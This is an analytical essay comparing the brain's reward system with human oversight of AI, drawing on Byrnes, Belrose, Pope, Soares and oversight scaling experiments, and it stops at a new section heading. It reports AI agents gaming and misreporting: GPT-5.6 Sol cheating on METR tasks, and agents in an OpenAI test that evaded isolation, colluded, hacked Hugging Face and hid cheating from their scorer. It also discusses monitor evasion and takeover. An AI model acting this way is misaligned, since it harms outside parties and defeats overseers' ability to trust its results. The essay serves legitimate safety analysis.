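Drives change as an animal grows up. *Testosterone differentially modulates the display of agonistic behavior and dominance over opponents* (2025) compared male hamsters before puberty and in adulthood. Testosterone increased attacks only in the young hamsters and scent marking only in the adults. The same hormone affected behaviour differently because the brain had matured.

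Timing may matter for the senses too. Mice have a second organ of smell, the vomeronasal organ, which detects scents from other mice. *Puberty is a Critical Period for Vomeronasal Organ Mediation of Socio-sexual Behavior* reports that males whose organ was removed around puberty were less attracted to female scents, and that part of their reward system responded less. Removing it in adulthood had subtler effects. Earlier studies found clear effects in adults too, so how much puberty matters here is uncertain.

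These changes all follow a schedule and don't respond to what the animal has learned. A drive does not become more sophisticated as its owner does, so a chemistry professor gets hungry in much the same way as a toddler. If the reward keeps up with the learner at all, it is mainly because the learner's own concepts extend the range of things the reward responds to.

One of Millidge's readers suggested a good example, the fear of death. Nobody learns to avoid death by dying, babies do not know what it is, and many things that can kill people today did not exist when the fear evolved. Millidge's explanation draws on Byrnes's account of how innate reactions become attached to learned ideas. Once a child's fear is attached to her concept of death, anything that brings death to mind can frighten her, including a diagnosis or a frayed electrical cable.

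Millidge points to one limit of the extension. Some people feel sure that a teleporter would kill a traveller if it took their body apart and built an exact copy somewhere else. Others feel sure that it wouldn't, although both groups presumably have much the same innate fears. Innate circuits contain no information about teleporters, so the answer depends on the concept of death that each person happens to have formed.

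The claim that reward grows with the learner is therefore only partly true of the brain. A highly capable AI might meet many cases like the teleporter. Its developers can collect new ratings and retrain the reward model as the AI improves, whereas the hypothalamus has no equivalent process. Retraining helps as long as the raters understand the new cases.

### An AI that keeps learning

Some of the difference between brains and AI would disappear if AI systems also learned for as long as they ran. Byrnes expects any AI that works like a brain to do this. He regards *continual learning*, which has no separate training phase, as central to human thought. A person without it could not form new memories. When a scientist spends ten minutes on a hard question, what she works out in the first five changes the connections in her brain, and she builds on those changes in the next five. A language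 model's weights don't change while it works on the same question.

A reader thought Byrnes had exaggerated the contrast. He argued that a language model's context window and weights play roles similar to people's short-term and long-term memory. The sedative Rohypnol, he noted, prevents people from forming lasting memories but, as he understood it, still lets them remember a name they heard a couple of minutes earlier. If so, remembering the name may not depend on the kind of lasting change Byrnes had in mind. The example mildly surprised Byrnes, but he kept his view because the biochemistry of memory is uncertain enough to allow for it. So the difference between brains and language models may be small over a few minutes but much larger over months.

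Byrnes believes that general intelligence requires continual learning or something with similar effects. An AI that learns continually could also receive reward throughout its life, as people do. But he argues that it would be harder to keep safe, because continued learning may change its aims. He imagines a new president who sincerely wants to serve her people and fears that power will corrupt her. She can give an honest accountant her bank passwords and meet regularly with a sensible friend, but she has no reliable way to decide today what she will want in a few years. Similarly, an AI that is honestly trying to help today will keep reading, thinking and having new ideas, and its developers cannot be sure that it will still be trying to help in six months.

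One precaution would be to save a copy of the AI while it is trustworthy and let the copy veto what the later version does. Byrnes thinks this might be a good idea but sees two weaknesses. The later version might learn to fool the copy, or it might have changed for the better, in which case the copy would hold it back.

Continual learning also makes tests go out of date. Belrose and Pope rely heavily on developers' ability to reset an AI's memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Byrnes objects that once a continually learning AI has done anything after the tests, even read the newspaper, it is no longer quite the system the developers tested. The problem would grow with the number of copies. He expects developers to train such an AI once and then run many copies in different jobs. Each copy would learn from its own job, so developers could infer less and less about the others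 from testing one.

Belrose answers that developers can make the learning part of the test by letting the AI learn for a while in several different environments and seeing what it becomes. She accepts that this kind of learning is less stable than training in separate phases. But instability damages an AI's abilities as well as its aims, so she wants a specific reason to think that the aims would suffer much more, and in ways developers would not notice.

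Her answer deals well with the newspaper, because developers can check whether a day's or a month's learning usually does any harm. It deals less well with the president, because a month of testing covers only a month of learning, in environments the testers thought of. There is also a possible reason of the kind she asks for. People notice when an AI loses an ability because it starts to fail at tasks, but an AI whose aims change may go on doing the tasks just as well, much as a corrupt president can still be very good at winning elections.

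Constant reward might catch such a change, which is the best argument for copying this feature of the brain. But the Parkinson's patients are a reason for caution. The reward signal could still influence their adult brains, so a faulty signal could lead some of them to gamble away their savings. An AI that never stopped learning would likewise remain vulnerable to its overseers' mistakes.

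## Whether the learner can outpace or exploit its overseer

The cortex and the reward circuits both consist of neurons and work at similar speeds. They also share one body, so each set of reward circuits has only one learner to steer. People who oversee AI may have neither advantage, because an AI could think much faster than they do and its developers could run a million copies of it. If the reward circuits can steer the cortex only because they keep up with it, their success is weak evidence that people could oversee an AI that outpaces them.

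A learner might also engage in *reward exploitation*, finding ways to get reward that defeat the reward's purpose. A slow overseer is less likely to notice this, but the overseer's slowness does not give the learner a reason to try it. Belrose and Pope accept that future AI may think too fast for people to supervise directly. They argue that developers could still give it good values, in which case its speed would matter much less.

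### Three billion reviewers

Byrnes argues that people are too slow to literally take the steering subsystem's place. He supposes that an AI running at human speed would have about 10 thoughts a second, and that each would need a reward and perhaps dozens of other signals. He also expects brain-like AI to run 10 to 100 times faster than people, with millions of copies existing soon after the first. These figures are assumptions, and it isn't obvious what counts as one thought.

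Even one copy at human speed would be too much for one person. If a reviewer needs 10 seconds to judge a thought, 10 thoughts a second would keep 100 reviewers busy. At 30 times human speed, the same copy would need 3,000. For a million copies, the sum is:

1,000,000 copies × 10 thoughts per second × 30 = 300 million thoughts per second

At 10 seconds per judgment, that would take 3 billion reviewers working around the clock, or 9 billion working eight-hour shifts, which is more than the world's population. The number of copies multiplies the work by a million, while their speed multiplies it by only 30.

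The brain doesn't run short of oversight, because every cortex comes with its own reward circuits, and they work automatically. For an AI, oversight would run short only if it relied on human judgment, because anyone who copied the AI would also copy a reward written in code.

Overseers could, however, judge finished work rather than every thought, much as the dopamine system leaves a lot of the feedback to the learner's own estimates. Suppose each copy delivers one result for every hour of work a person would have needed. At 30 times human speed, a million copies would deliver 30 million results an hour. If each result took ten minutes to check, 5 million reviewers could check them all, and 50,000 could check a random 1%.

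A sample like this would quickly reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If one result in a million were dangerous, the copies would produce 30 dangerous results an hour. The reviewers would catch one about every three hours, and by then roughly 100 would have gone out. That delay might be acceptable for spreadsheet errors, but not for an AI copying itself to a computer outside its developers' control.

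### Automated graders and towers of AI

Developers can also have a reward model do the judging. Byrnes agrees that this would overcome the limit on speed, but he still objects that the model would punish only the lies it catches. A faster grader would apply the same standard more often without improving it.

A learned grader may also have errors that an AI can find. The reader who asked Byrnes how a small critic could train a large actor discussed this problem by comparing a language model used as a grader with the brainstem's spider detector. Some unusual sights will fool any detector, but spiders do not search for them. An AI that gained reward by fooling its grader would be a much harder test, because training would push it towards the grader's mistakes. The reader suggested using a language model only for jobs like the spider detector's, where the learner seldom has much to gain by fooling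 the grader.

Byrnes has also considered a tower of AIs, in which each one steers a slightly more capable one above it, and a pyramid, in which several weaker AIs together steer a stronger one. He doubts either would work. He argues that an AI could not read and judge the thoughts of an equally capable AI in real time, and probably could not even if it ran a thousand times faster.

He also points out that developers would have to make the first safe AI in the tower by some other method. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that, without a conceptual breakthrough, the kind of AI he expects would scheme against its makers. If developers did build a safe one, he would rather use it to solve human problems than to control a more powerful AI.

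His first doubt applies less to today's language models, because they do much of their reasoning in written text that another model can read. The text may leave out some of what influences the model, but it is far easier to follow than a pattern of activity in a network. The problem at the base of the tower is more serious, because it would remain even if every AI ran at the same speed.

### Rats that chose electricity over food

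An animal can exploit its reward circuits if it can reach them directly. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) recounts how the psychologist James Olds discovered this accidentally when he tried to place an electrode in a rat's midbrain and missed. Whenever the rat went to one corner of a large box, Olds gave its brain a mild pulse of current, and it kept going back there. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, X-rays suggested that the electrode's tip was in or near the septal area, towards the front of the brain, though nobody confirmed this. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner published the discovery as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954).

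Olds could lead the rat almost anywhere in the box by rewarding each step with current. He then kept it without food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms. He delivered the current halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to go there, and it always stopped there and never went on to the food. Another rat had a lever that turned on the current, and it pressed the lever about once every five seconds. After Olds switched the current off, it pressed about seven more times and then went to sleep.

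*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that rats pressed a lever up to 7,000 times an hour to stimulate their own brains. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. In another experiment, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet before they could get more current. They endured stronger shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would endure to eat.

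The effect depended on where the electrode was. A rat with the electrode farther forward, in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times a day whether it could press for one hour or all 24. Olds took this as a sign that such rats could get enough, but he saw no similar limit with electrodes in the hypothalamus.

A rat that ignores food for an electric current is getting reward without the benefits that reward evolved to secure. The rat did not plan this, since Olds built the equipment and put the pedal where a rat would step on it while looking out of the box's only opening. Rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in their first hour even when it did nothing. The experiments show that a learner with direct access to its reward may neglect everything else, but not that an intelligent learner would go looking for such access.

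### Appetite drugs and toy spiders

People are intelligent enough to look for ways around their reward system, and Byrnes thinks they have already found some. He asked the same reader what it would look like if the brainstem failed to supervise a more capable cortex, and gave the example of Ozempic, a drug that reduces appetite. He dislikes describing the steering subsystem as an agent with wishes, but says that if it were one, it would want people to eat more in certain conditions, and taking Ozempic defeats that wish. His other examples were the stimulant Adderall, melatonin and caffeine.

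The reader had expected that if the critic were too weak, a cortex would discover strange flaws in it without any technology. Drugs and realistic toy spiders are the work of many people, not of one learning subsystem. A toy spider dangling beside his bed might fool his brainstem and startle him, but somebody else would have to hang it there. His own cortex rarely leads him to set up things that fool his brainstem's visual detectors, though putting up posters of Taylor Swift may be an exception.

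The reader's distinction helps explain how the brain's arrangement could last so long. A person living alone, without medicines or machines, has few ways to interfere with hunger. But Byrnes's examples show that the reward system's protection came partly from people's lack of knowledge and tools, not just from the design of its circuits. So it may not hold against an AI with technical skill and many copies of itself.

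Taking Ozempic doesn't clearly defeat the steering subsystem as a whole, though. People usually take it to be healthier or more attractive, so one innate drive may have outweighed another, as it may in a celibate monk. The same could happen in an AI with several rewards, and its developers might not like which drive prevailed.

Some drives may also resist exploitation because their reward weakens as it becomes easier to get. Another reader asked Byrnes why people don't form groups and spend all their time admiring one another. Byrnes said he did not fully understand human social instincts, but suggested that admiration is most rewarding when it comes from someone the recipient sees as important. If a friend admires a man whatever he does, he begins to take her for granted and tries to impress someone else.

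Byrnes thinks evolution could deal with reward exploitation by changing the reward function in this way, and he knows of no case where it changed the learning algorithm instead. The reader suspected the problem was harder, and asked how developers would cope if an AI's circumstances changed faster than they could edit its reward. Evolution had the same difficulty with modern drugs, which arrived too quickly for it to respond.

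### Why people refuse drugs they would enjoy

Many people believe that cocaine would feel very good but have no wish to try it. This is puzzling if a sufficiently intelligent learner always seeks the strongest reward it knows about. Byrnes argues that people judge the plan by the values they have now, before the drug has changed them, so knowing that it would produce a strong reward does not make the idea attractive.

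The earlier formula for reward prediction errors shows how this could work. Suppose a woman associates cocaine with ruined lives, so the idea of taking it has a value of −2. A dose would give a reward of 10, but until she takes one, there is no error to learn from and the value stays at −2, however much she reads about the drug. The first dose produces an error of 10 − (−2) = 12. If each dose moves the value by a tenth of the error, the value rises to −0.8. The second dose raises it to 0.28, which makes the idea attractive. Addiction is much more complicated, but the example shows how the same learning process can protect someone before the first dose and harm her afterward.

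The rats that ran short of sodium approached the salt lever before they had tasted salt in their new state. This is not a counterexample, because they already knew the taste and their innate circuits could respond to the expectation of it. Someone who has never taken cocaine has not learned to predict its effects, so such circuits have no prediction to respond to.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to a robot that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. The robot will probably come to want the button pressed. It may know that a wire runs from the button to its reward, but it won't necessarily want to cut open the wall and connect the wire directly, because that would destroy the button, which is what it values.

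A third reader thought this was too delicate to rely on. The reader argued that a very simple robot might seek only a video of somebody pressing the button, while a more capable one would try to get the real button pressed. A slightly more capable one still might target the wire. Byrnes replied that a robot that kept learning would find that the video brought no reward and stop seeking it. The reader suspected that evolution gave people their concern for the real world and that an AI could not get it from its own rewards alone, but the exchange did not settle the question.

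Byrnes's argument is plausible but less reassuring for overseers than it may seem. He expects the robot to seize the button if it can. It would then get its reward without having to touch the wire or do what its owner wanted.

### Models that exploit their scorers

Current AI systems sometimes treat a test as the robot treats its button. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that it had detected cheating on software tasks more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test or used a strategy that the task did not allow.

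The cheating made it hard to tell how capable the model was, which is one of the things overseers need to know to decide how closely to watch it. METR usually estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

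METR cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see. If a later model showed much less of it, that model might be more honest or only better at avoiding detection. METR says ordinary testing before release could not establish which.

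Cheating on a test does not prove that a model learned to cheat for reward. Byrnes made this point in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* when people described the lies of an earlier OpenAI model, o3, as "reward hacking". He defines the term as getting a high reward in training through a strategy that the people who set up the reward did not want. Their examples of o3 lying came from ordinary use, when the model receives no reward. Its training might have rewarded lying, but the examples could not show whether it had. METR's tests likewise show that GPT-5.6 Sol exploits scorers, but not where that behavior came from.

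A more serious case followed in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

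Most of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had a task that was impossible to pass honestly because of a mistake in the test. Within hours the group had found a way to produce the required answers, but the agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not included that check. The agents spent days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate instead of giving it up, which fits Byrnes's worry that the threat of detection encourages concealment.

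The agents' motive seems to have been fairly narrow. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they tried hard to fool the scorer but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigation found no general plan to escape human control, but an outside company was still hacked.

The agents also reached some goals together that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Copies of an AI can apparently work together within hours, and against a scorer they all share. This weakens the earlier excuse for the brainstem's defeats, that they took many people working together.

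### How often a weaker overseer succeeds

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to prevent that. The instructions supplied the motive, so the models did not have to develop their own.

The experimenters rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

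1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one time in 11, or about 9%. Each model had separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. Engels and colleagues compared these with its general ability, as rated by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system with 400 more points of general ability than the overseer.

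| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mafia** | Villagers find the hidden killer among them | 13.5% | Both sides improve, the overseers faster |
| **Debate** | A judge picks the correct side of an argument | 51.7% | Judges improve and debaters stay about the same |
| **Backdoor Code** | An auditor finds a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Attackers improve much faster than auditors |
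| **Wargames** | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | Monitors improve and escaping AIs stay about the same |

Success generally fell further as the gap grew. The result for debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. But the percentages come from trend lines that the researchers fitted to the games, and some of the games went better for the overseer. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers did not win much more than half the time against the weakest auditors. More capable attackers wrote working backdoors more often but did not hide them any better.

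The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers like the one Belrose and Pope propose. Whether a chain helps depends on which side has the advantage when both players have the same general ability. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, but the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage. With one step, the overseer is effectively 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each overseer is effectively 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time. Every step has to succeed, so the chain works 0.76⁴, or about 33%, of the time. With eight steps the figure falls to 27%, because there are more chances to fail.

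If the game gives neither side an advantage, using a chain of AIs slightly lowers the chance that oversight succeeds. Overseeing across an 800-point gap in one step succeeds about 1% of the time, while two steps of 400 points both succeed 0.8% of the time. A chain is therefore most useful where checking is already easier than cheating.

If a single failure of oversight could be permanent, the risk accumulates with each round. With a 1% chance of failure per round, the chance of avoiding any failure drops below half after 69 rounds. This assumes that the rounds are independent, but copies of one AI may share a flaw and fail together.

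The games are much simpler than real oversight. Models that act out an escape in a story may not be able to escape in reality, and models told to deceive may behave differently from models that learned to deceive in training. Engels and colleagues also used models such as GPT-4o, which newer systems have far surpassed, so the trends may not have continued.

The games also don't test speed. The players took turns or submitted finished work, so a faster model had no advantage. The games are evidence about differences in ability when one side is already trying to win. The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence about motive, because that model exploited its scorer without being told to.

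The best evidence on whether AI can produce more material than people can check comes from the Hugging Face investigation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They could not read them all, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They still worked out most of what had happened.

There is no comparable evidence about speed alone, and Byrnes's figures are a forecast. If an AI isn't trying to exploit its overseers, greater speed may just give them more work to check, but if it is, they have less time to stop it.

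## Whether reproductive fitness is the right measure of success

Natural selection kept the human reward circuits because enough of the people who had them left descendants, whether or not those people did what anyone intended. Developers judge their oversight of an AI by whether the system does what people intend, including when nobody can check. A way of steering behavior could meet one of these standards without meeting the other, so whether the brain is a case of successful steering depends on which standard is used.

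### Three standards

Biologists measure *reproductive fitness* by how many copies of an animal's genes reach later generations. *Inclusive genetic fitness* is a broader measure that also includes the copies an animal helps its relatives pass on. By this standard, the brain's steering works if people's desires lead them to spread their genes about as well as they could.

Another standard is whether people's behaviour satisfies their innate drives, such as hunger, affection and the wish for approval. A person can also judge her life by her *considered values*, the things she would still care about after thinking carefully.

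Someone who eats when she is hungry and keeps away from cliffs usually does well by all three standards. Other cases divide them.

| Case | Reproductive fitness | Innate drives | Considered values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contraception.** A couple want no more children. | Usually a failure, because they leave fewer descendants than they could | Success for the sex drive, though a wish for another baby might go unmet | Success, if they chose it freely |
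| **Addiction.** A man keeps taking heroin although he wants to stop. | Usually a failure, because it harms his health and his care for his children | Mixed, because the drug is very rewarding but he neglects food, safety and friends | Failure |
| **Adoption.** A couple raise a child who is not related to them. | Failure, if they have fewer children of their own as a result | Success, because caring for the child satisfies their parental affection | Success, if they stand by the choice |
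| **Hunger strike.** A prisoner refuses food for a political cause. | Usually a failure, unless it helps her relatives enough to make up for the risk | Disputed, because hunger goes unmet but pride may outweigh it | Success, if she would still support the cause after careful thought |

Contraception is therefore a failure of the brain's steering if we judge by fitness, but a success if we judge by people's considered values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explains in *Thou Art Godshatter* how the two came to differ. The brain does not perform "a check for reproductive efficacy before granting us sexual pleasure". Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century, so people could not have aimed at it.

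If success means satisfying innate drives, the hunger strike is hard to classify. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes gives the innate drive he calls Approval Reward a large role in morality and self-image, so the striker's pride may have outweighed her hunger. As with the monk's celibacy, this kind of explanation makes the standard very easy to meet.

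The right standard also depends on what the human overseers correspond to. If they correspond to evolution, the standard is reproductive fitness, which people often fail to meet. If they correspond to the brain's steering subsystem, the standard is the innate drives, which people usually satisfy. People look best when judged by their considered values, but that standard is the least relevant to oversight because those values belong to the learner. A hunger striker meets that standard by overruling her hunger. An AI that did the same would refuse its developers' instructions on principle, and even if its principles were good, that would not show that the developers could steer it.

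### Whether fitness was ever the target

Pessimists often use contraception as a warning about AI. Kaj Sotala sets out their argument in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* before criticising it. They argue that evolution optimised humans for fitness but humans did not end up pursuing it, so developers who train an AI for human values should not expect it to pursue those values.

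Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that people value things other than reproductive fitness. He asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that finds safe places to live more efficiently. A person who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse. He also says most parents would still love their children if the children somehow stopped having genomes. He accepts that evolution has probably already found any small change to human psychology that would greatly increase fitness. Even so, people regularly give up some fitness for other things they value.

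Soares then claims, more controversially, that the future would not be very good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness. Love of children and the spread of genes were closely linked in the environment where humans evolved. He expects small mismatches like the one between these two to grow when a learner becomes much better at pursuing its own aims.

Jacob Cannell reaches the opposite conclusion in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He measures a species' success by its population, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. By this measure, it doesn't matter that people use condoms, or even that most individuals fail to reproduce, as long as the species thrives. He adds that some people do seem to pursue something like fitness, including nobles who cared intensely about their bloodlines.

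One reader objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whether or not the population grows. Suppose carriers of a gene have slightly more children than their neighbours, but each additional carrier slightly reduces the number of children everyone has. The gene spreads through the whole population even if the population then dies out. Cannell replied that selection also acts on larger groups, so a group full of such genes would lose out to others. The reader thought selection between groups was much weaker than selection within a population.

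Their dispute affects the verdict on humans, but neither version of fitness is a good measure of success for oversight. Cannell's version allows most individuals to fail, whereas a single AI that escaped its developers' control could do serious damage. The reader's version counts a gene as successful even if it destroys the population that carries it.

Sotala doubts that evolution had a single target. In his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, and the direction of selection can reverse. For example, selection can favour bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote, then later favour bacteria that save energy by making neither. Evolution also gave people many separate motives, from the wish for children to the wish to make art. Sotala suggests that developers could train an AI towards one explicit goal from the start, so it might pursue that goal more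 reliably than people pursue fitness.

A reader of Sotala's essay replied that the warning about AI doesn't require a single target. People have to work out how to act on abstract drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, so the same drives can suddenly produce very different behaviour. For example, people eradicated smallpox without acquiring a new drive to eradicate diseases. Sotala agreed that behaviour can change a great deal, but thought our ancestors would still have understood the motive for eradicating smallpox. They hated disease too, and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. He thought people would generally be happy with the result if an AI's drives extended to new situations in that way.

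If success is measured by whether innate drives persist, Sotala's example supports the brain precedent, because old motives survived a huge change in people's abilities. But if evolution had no target, the brain cannot also be an example of a designer getting what it aimed for. Soares agrees that evolution does not want anything, but this does not reassure him. He thinks a powerful AI might decide that human wishes were too confused to count as clear goals, and doubts it would care about them anyway.

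### The failures that left no descendants

Everyone alive today descends from ancestors who all had children. Many of those ancestors' contemporaries had none, in some cases presumably because their drives steered them badly. Evidence from living people and animals therefore comes from lineages whose drives steered them well enough to reproduce.

Suppose 1,000 lineages each start with a different set of reward circuits, and only ten of these sets keep animals alive and breeding. A biologist who studies the surviving lineages much later will find that the reward circuits steer behavior successfully in all ten, even though only 1% of the original sets worked. Developers who design a reward for a new kind of AI are in the position of the original 1,000 lineages, before any have died out.

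David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this process in 1991. Their creatures lived in a simple virtual world with predators, food and obstacles. Each creature had one network that chose its actions and another that rated its situation as good or bad. Simulated genes fixed the rating network for life, while the action network learned from the ratings. Creatures with bad rating networks got better at harmful behaviour, such as running towards predators. Useful rating networks spread only after many generations had died.

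Cannell accepts that people could not have found themselves in a world where their own species had failed. But if intelligence often caused species to stop reproducing, he would expect archaeologists to find traces of such species, such as intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out or ruined cities built by early relatives of elephants. The lack of such traces is weak evidence that intelligence rarely has this effect, because it could also mean that no other species became intelligent enough to face the risk.

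Byrnes points out that evolution solves every problem by trial and error, whether an engineer would find it easy or hard. The number of discarded failures therefore doesn't show how hard it would be to design a good reward deliberately. The selection effect is also weak evidence against the reliability of the circuits people have now. Babies born today haven't yet been selected for whether their own drives work, so their later lives are a reasonably fair test of those circuits.

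### How often human steering fails

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Suicide data* that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or 1.1% of all deaths. The age-adjusted annual rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). The share of deaths is closer to a lifetime risk than the annual rate is. WHO had to rely on modelling for countries with about 61% of the world's suicides, and it considers under-reporting likely.

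Suicide is usually a failure by the standard of fitness if the person might still have had children or was caring for young ones. It also overrides the fear of death, although the person may be acting on another innate drive, the drive to escape pain. By the standard of the person's considered values, suicide is a failure if they would not have stood by the decision after careful thought, and someone in a temporary crisis might well not have.

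The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that 64 million people had drug use disorders, about a fifth of the 292 million people who used drugs in 2022, according to Political Economist's *World Drug Report 2024* (2024). The number of users rose to 331 million in 2024, or 6.2% of people aged 15 to 64, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). Based on these figures, roughly 1.2% of people in that age group have a disorder, though the estimates come from different years.

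Drug use alone is not necessarily a failure by any of the three standards. Addiction is clearly a failure by the person's considered values when they want to stop and cannot. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* found that only one in 12 people with drug use disorders is in treatment.

Psychopathy is not a standard psychiatric diagnosis and has no comparable official count. A psychopath who cares nothing for others might have many children, satisfy all his drives and approve of his own life after careful thought. He would then pass all three standards, but the people he cheated would be unlikely to call him a success. Developers are in a position more like theirs than his. They judge an AI by how it treats others, so it could satisfy every reward it had and still be what they were trying to avoid.

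In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes quotes Belrose and Pope as saying that human alignment works strikingly well but is "highly imperfect". Even a failure rate of around 1% could be dangerous, depending on whether the failures happen separately or together.

### A thousand people and a thousand copies

Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 1% chance of becoming seriously dishonest, independently of the others. About ten will probably become dishonest. At least one almost certainly will, but the chance that more than 30 will is below one in a million. The honest majority can check the accounts, report thefts and put someone else in charge.

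Now suppose developers train one AI model with a 1% chance of the same fault, then run 1,000 copies of it. The expected number of failures is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no copy is dishonest and a 1% chance that all of them are. If all of them are dishonest, no honest copies are left to notice the problem.

| | 1,000 separately raised people | 1,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
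| **Chance of each one failing** | 1% | 1% |
| **Average number of failures** | 10 | 10 |
| **Chance of no failures** | About 0.004% | 99% |
| **Chance that all fail** | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

The calculation for the AI assumes that every copy has the fault and that the fault appears in every context. Real copies get different instructions and do different jobs. If a faulty model misbehaved in only 2% of contexts, about 20 of its 1,000 copies would fail at any one time. Copies that kept learning would also become less alike. In the Hugging Face attack, more than half of the agents joined in, so a large group can fail together even if some agents don't.

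People's failures are also partly correlated. People share innate drives, and a war or a political movement can lead millions of them to do the same terrible things. But they differ in their genes and upbringing, so some of them usually object. The human record may therefore make the risk from AI look smaller than it is, even if each AI is as trustworthy as the average person.

### Testing before release

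Copying also gives developers an advantage, because testing one copy of a model reveals much more about the other copies than testing one person reveals about other people. Developers can also reset the model and repeat a test, as Belrose and Pope emphasise. If a fault appears in 1% of test situations, 500 independent tests have a 99.3% chance of revealing it at least once. Developers can then retrain the model before anyone uses it.

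The philosopher William MacAskill considers this one of several reasons not to rely on the comparison with evolution. Evolution had no goal of producing animals that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas developers can deliberately test an AI in strange and difficult ones. They can also train it not to seek power, while he thinks evolution strongly favored the desire for it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks that if breeders had selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, people would probably show those traits across the current range of human behaviour. If the most capable of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he expects it could work far beyond present human abilities before it broke down. On this view, contraception shows what happens when nobody is selecting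 for the right traits.

Soares doubts that tests can cover the situation that matters most, in which an AI has a real chance to take control from people. He compares the optimists to someone who trains squirrels to reproduce and, when the training works, concludes that the squirrels would never invent birth control. Squirrels are not clever enough to invent it, so their behaviour now shows little about what they would do if they were. He also expects a capable AI to find ways to tell a simulated opportunity from a real one.

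Developers would still have a theory about how the AI will behave, but Soares expects that theory to be as fallible as other first theories. Newton's mechanics, for example, passed many tests but gave wrong answers at very high energies. Physicists could correct the theory afterward, but if an AI had already taken control, its developers could not give it a bad rating and retrain it.

Pope thinks an AI will become safe before it reaches that point. He argues that human values are easy for a network to learn and to use in its decisions, so it should acquire them well before it could destroy civilisation. Soares agrees that an AI will easily learn what people want but doubts that it will adopt those goals. If Pope is right about the order, an AI will already have human values when it gets its first dangerous opportunity, so it will not be inclined to take it. Ordinary tests can support his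 view by showing good behaviour at each stage, but they cannot rule out a change of behaviour when the opportunity is real. The 500 tests in the example can find a fault that appears in 1% of test situations, but no number of tests would find one that appears only outside tests.

Oversight could also be useful without being perfect. MacAskill recommends combining many measures that "all help a bit in expectation", in a discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, which responds to his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. If an AI has a 1% chance of a dangerous fault, and each of three safeguards catches half of the faults that reach it, the chance of an uncaught fault falls to 0.125%. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such measures would bring the risk of an AI takeover even below 50%. The gain depends on the safeguards having different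 weaknesses. If all three rely on the AI behaving in tests as it would elsewhere, an AI that can recognise a test may get past them all.

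## What weak-to-strong experiments on language models have found

When Burns and colleagues at OpenAI began their experiments, they couldn't directly test whether people can oversee an AI much smarter than themselves, because no AI was capable enough. Instead, they had a small language model supervise a much larger one, with the small model standing in for people and the large one for the superhuman AI. The experimenters knew the correct answers, so they could measure how much performance the large model loses by learning from a weak supervisor.

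### A small model in place of people

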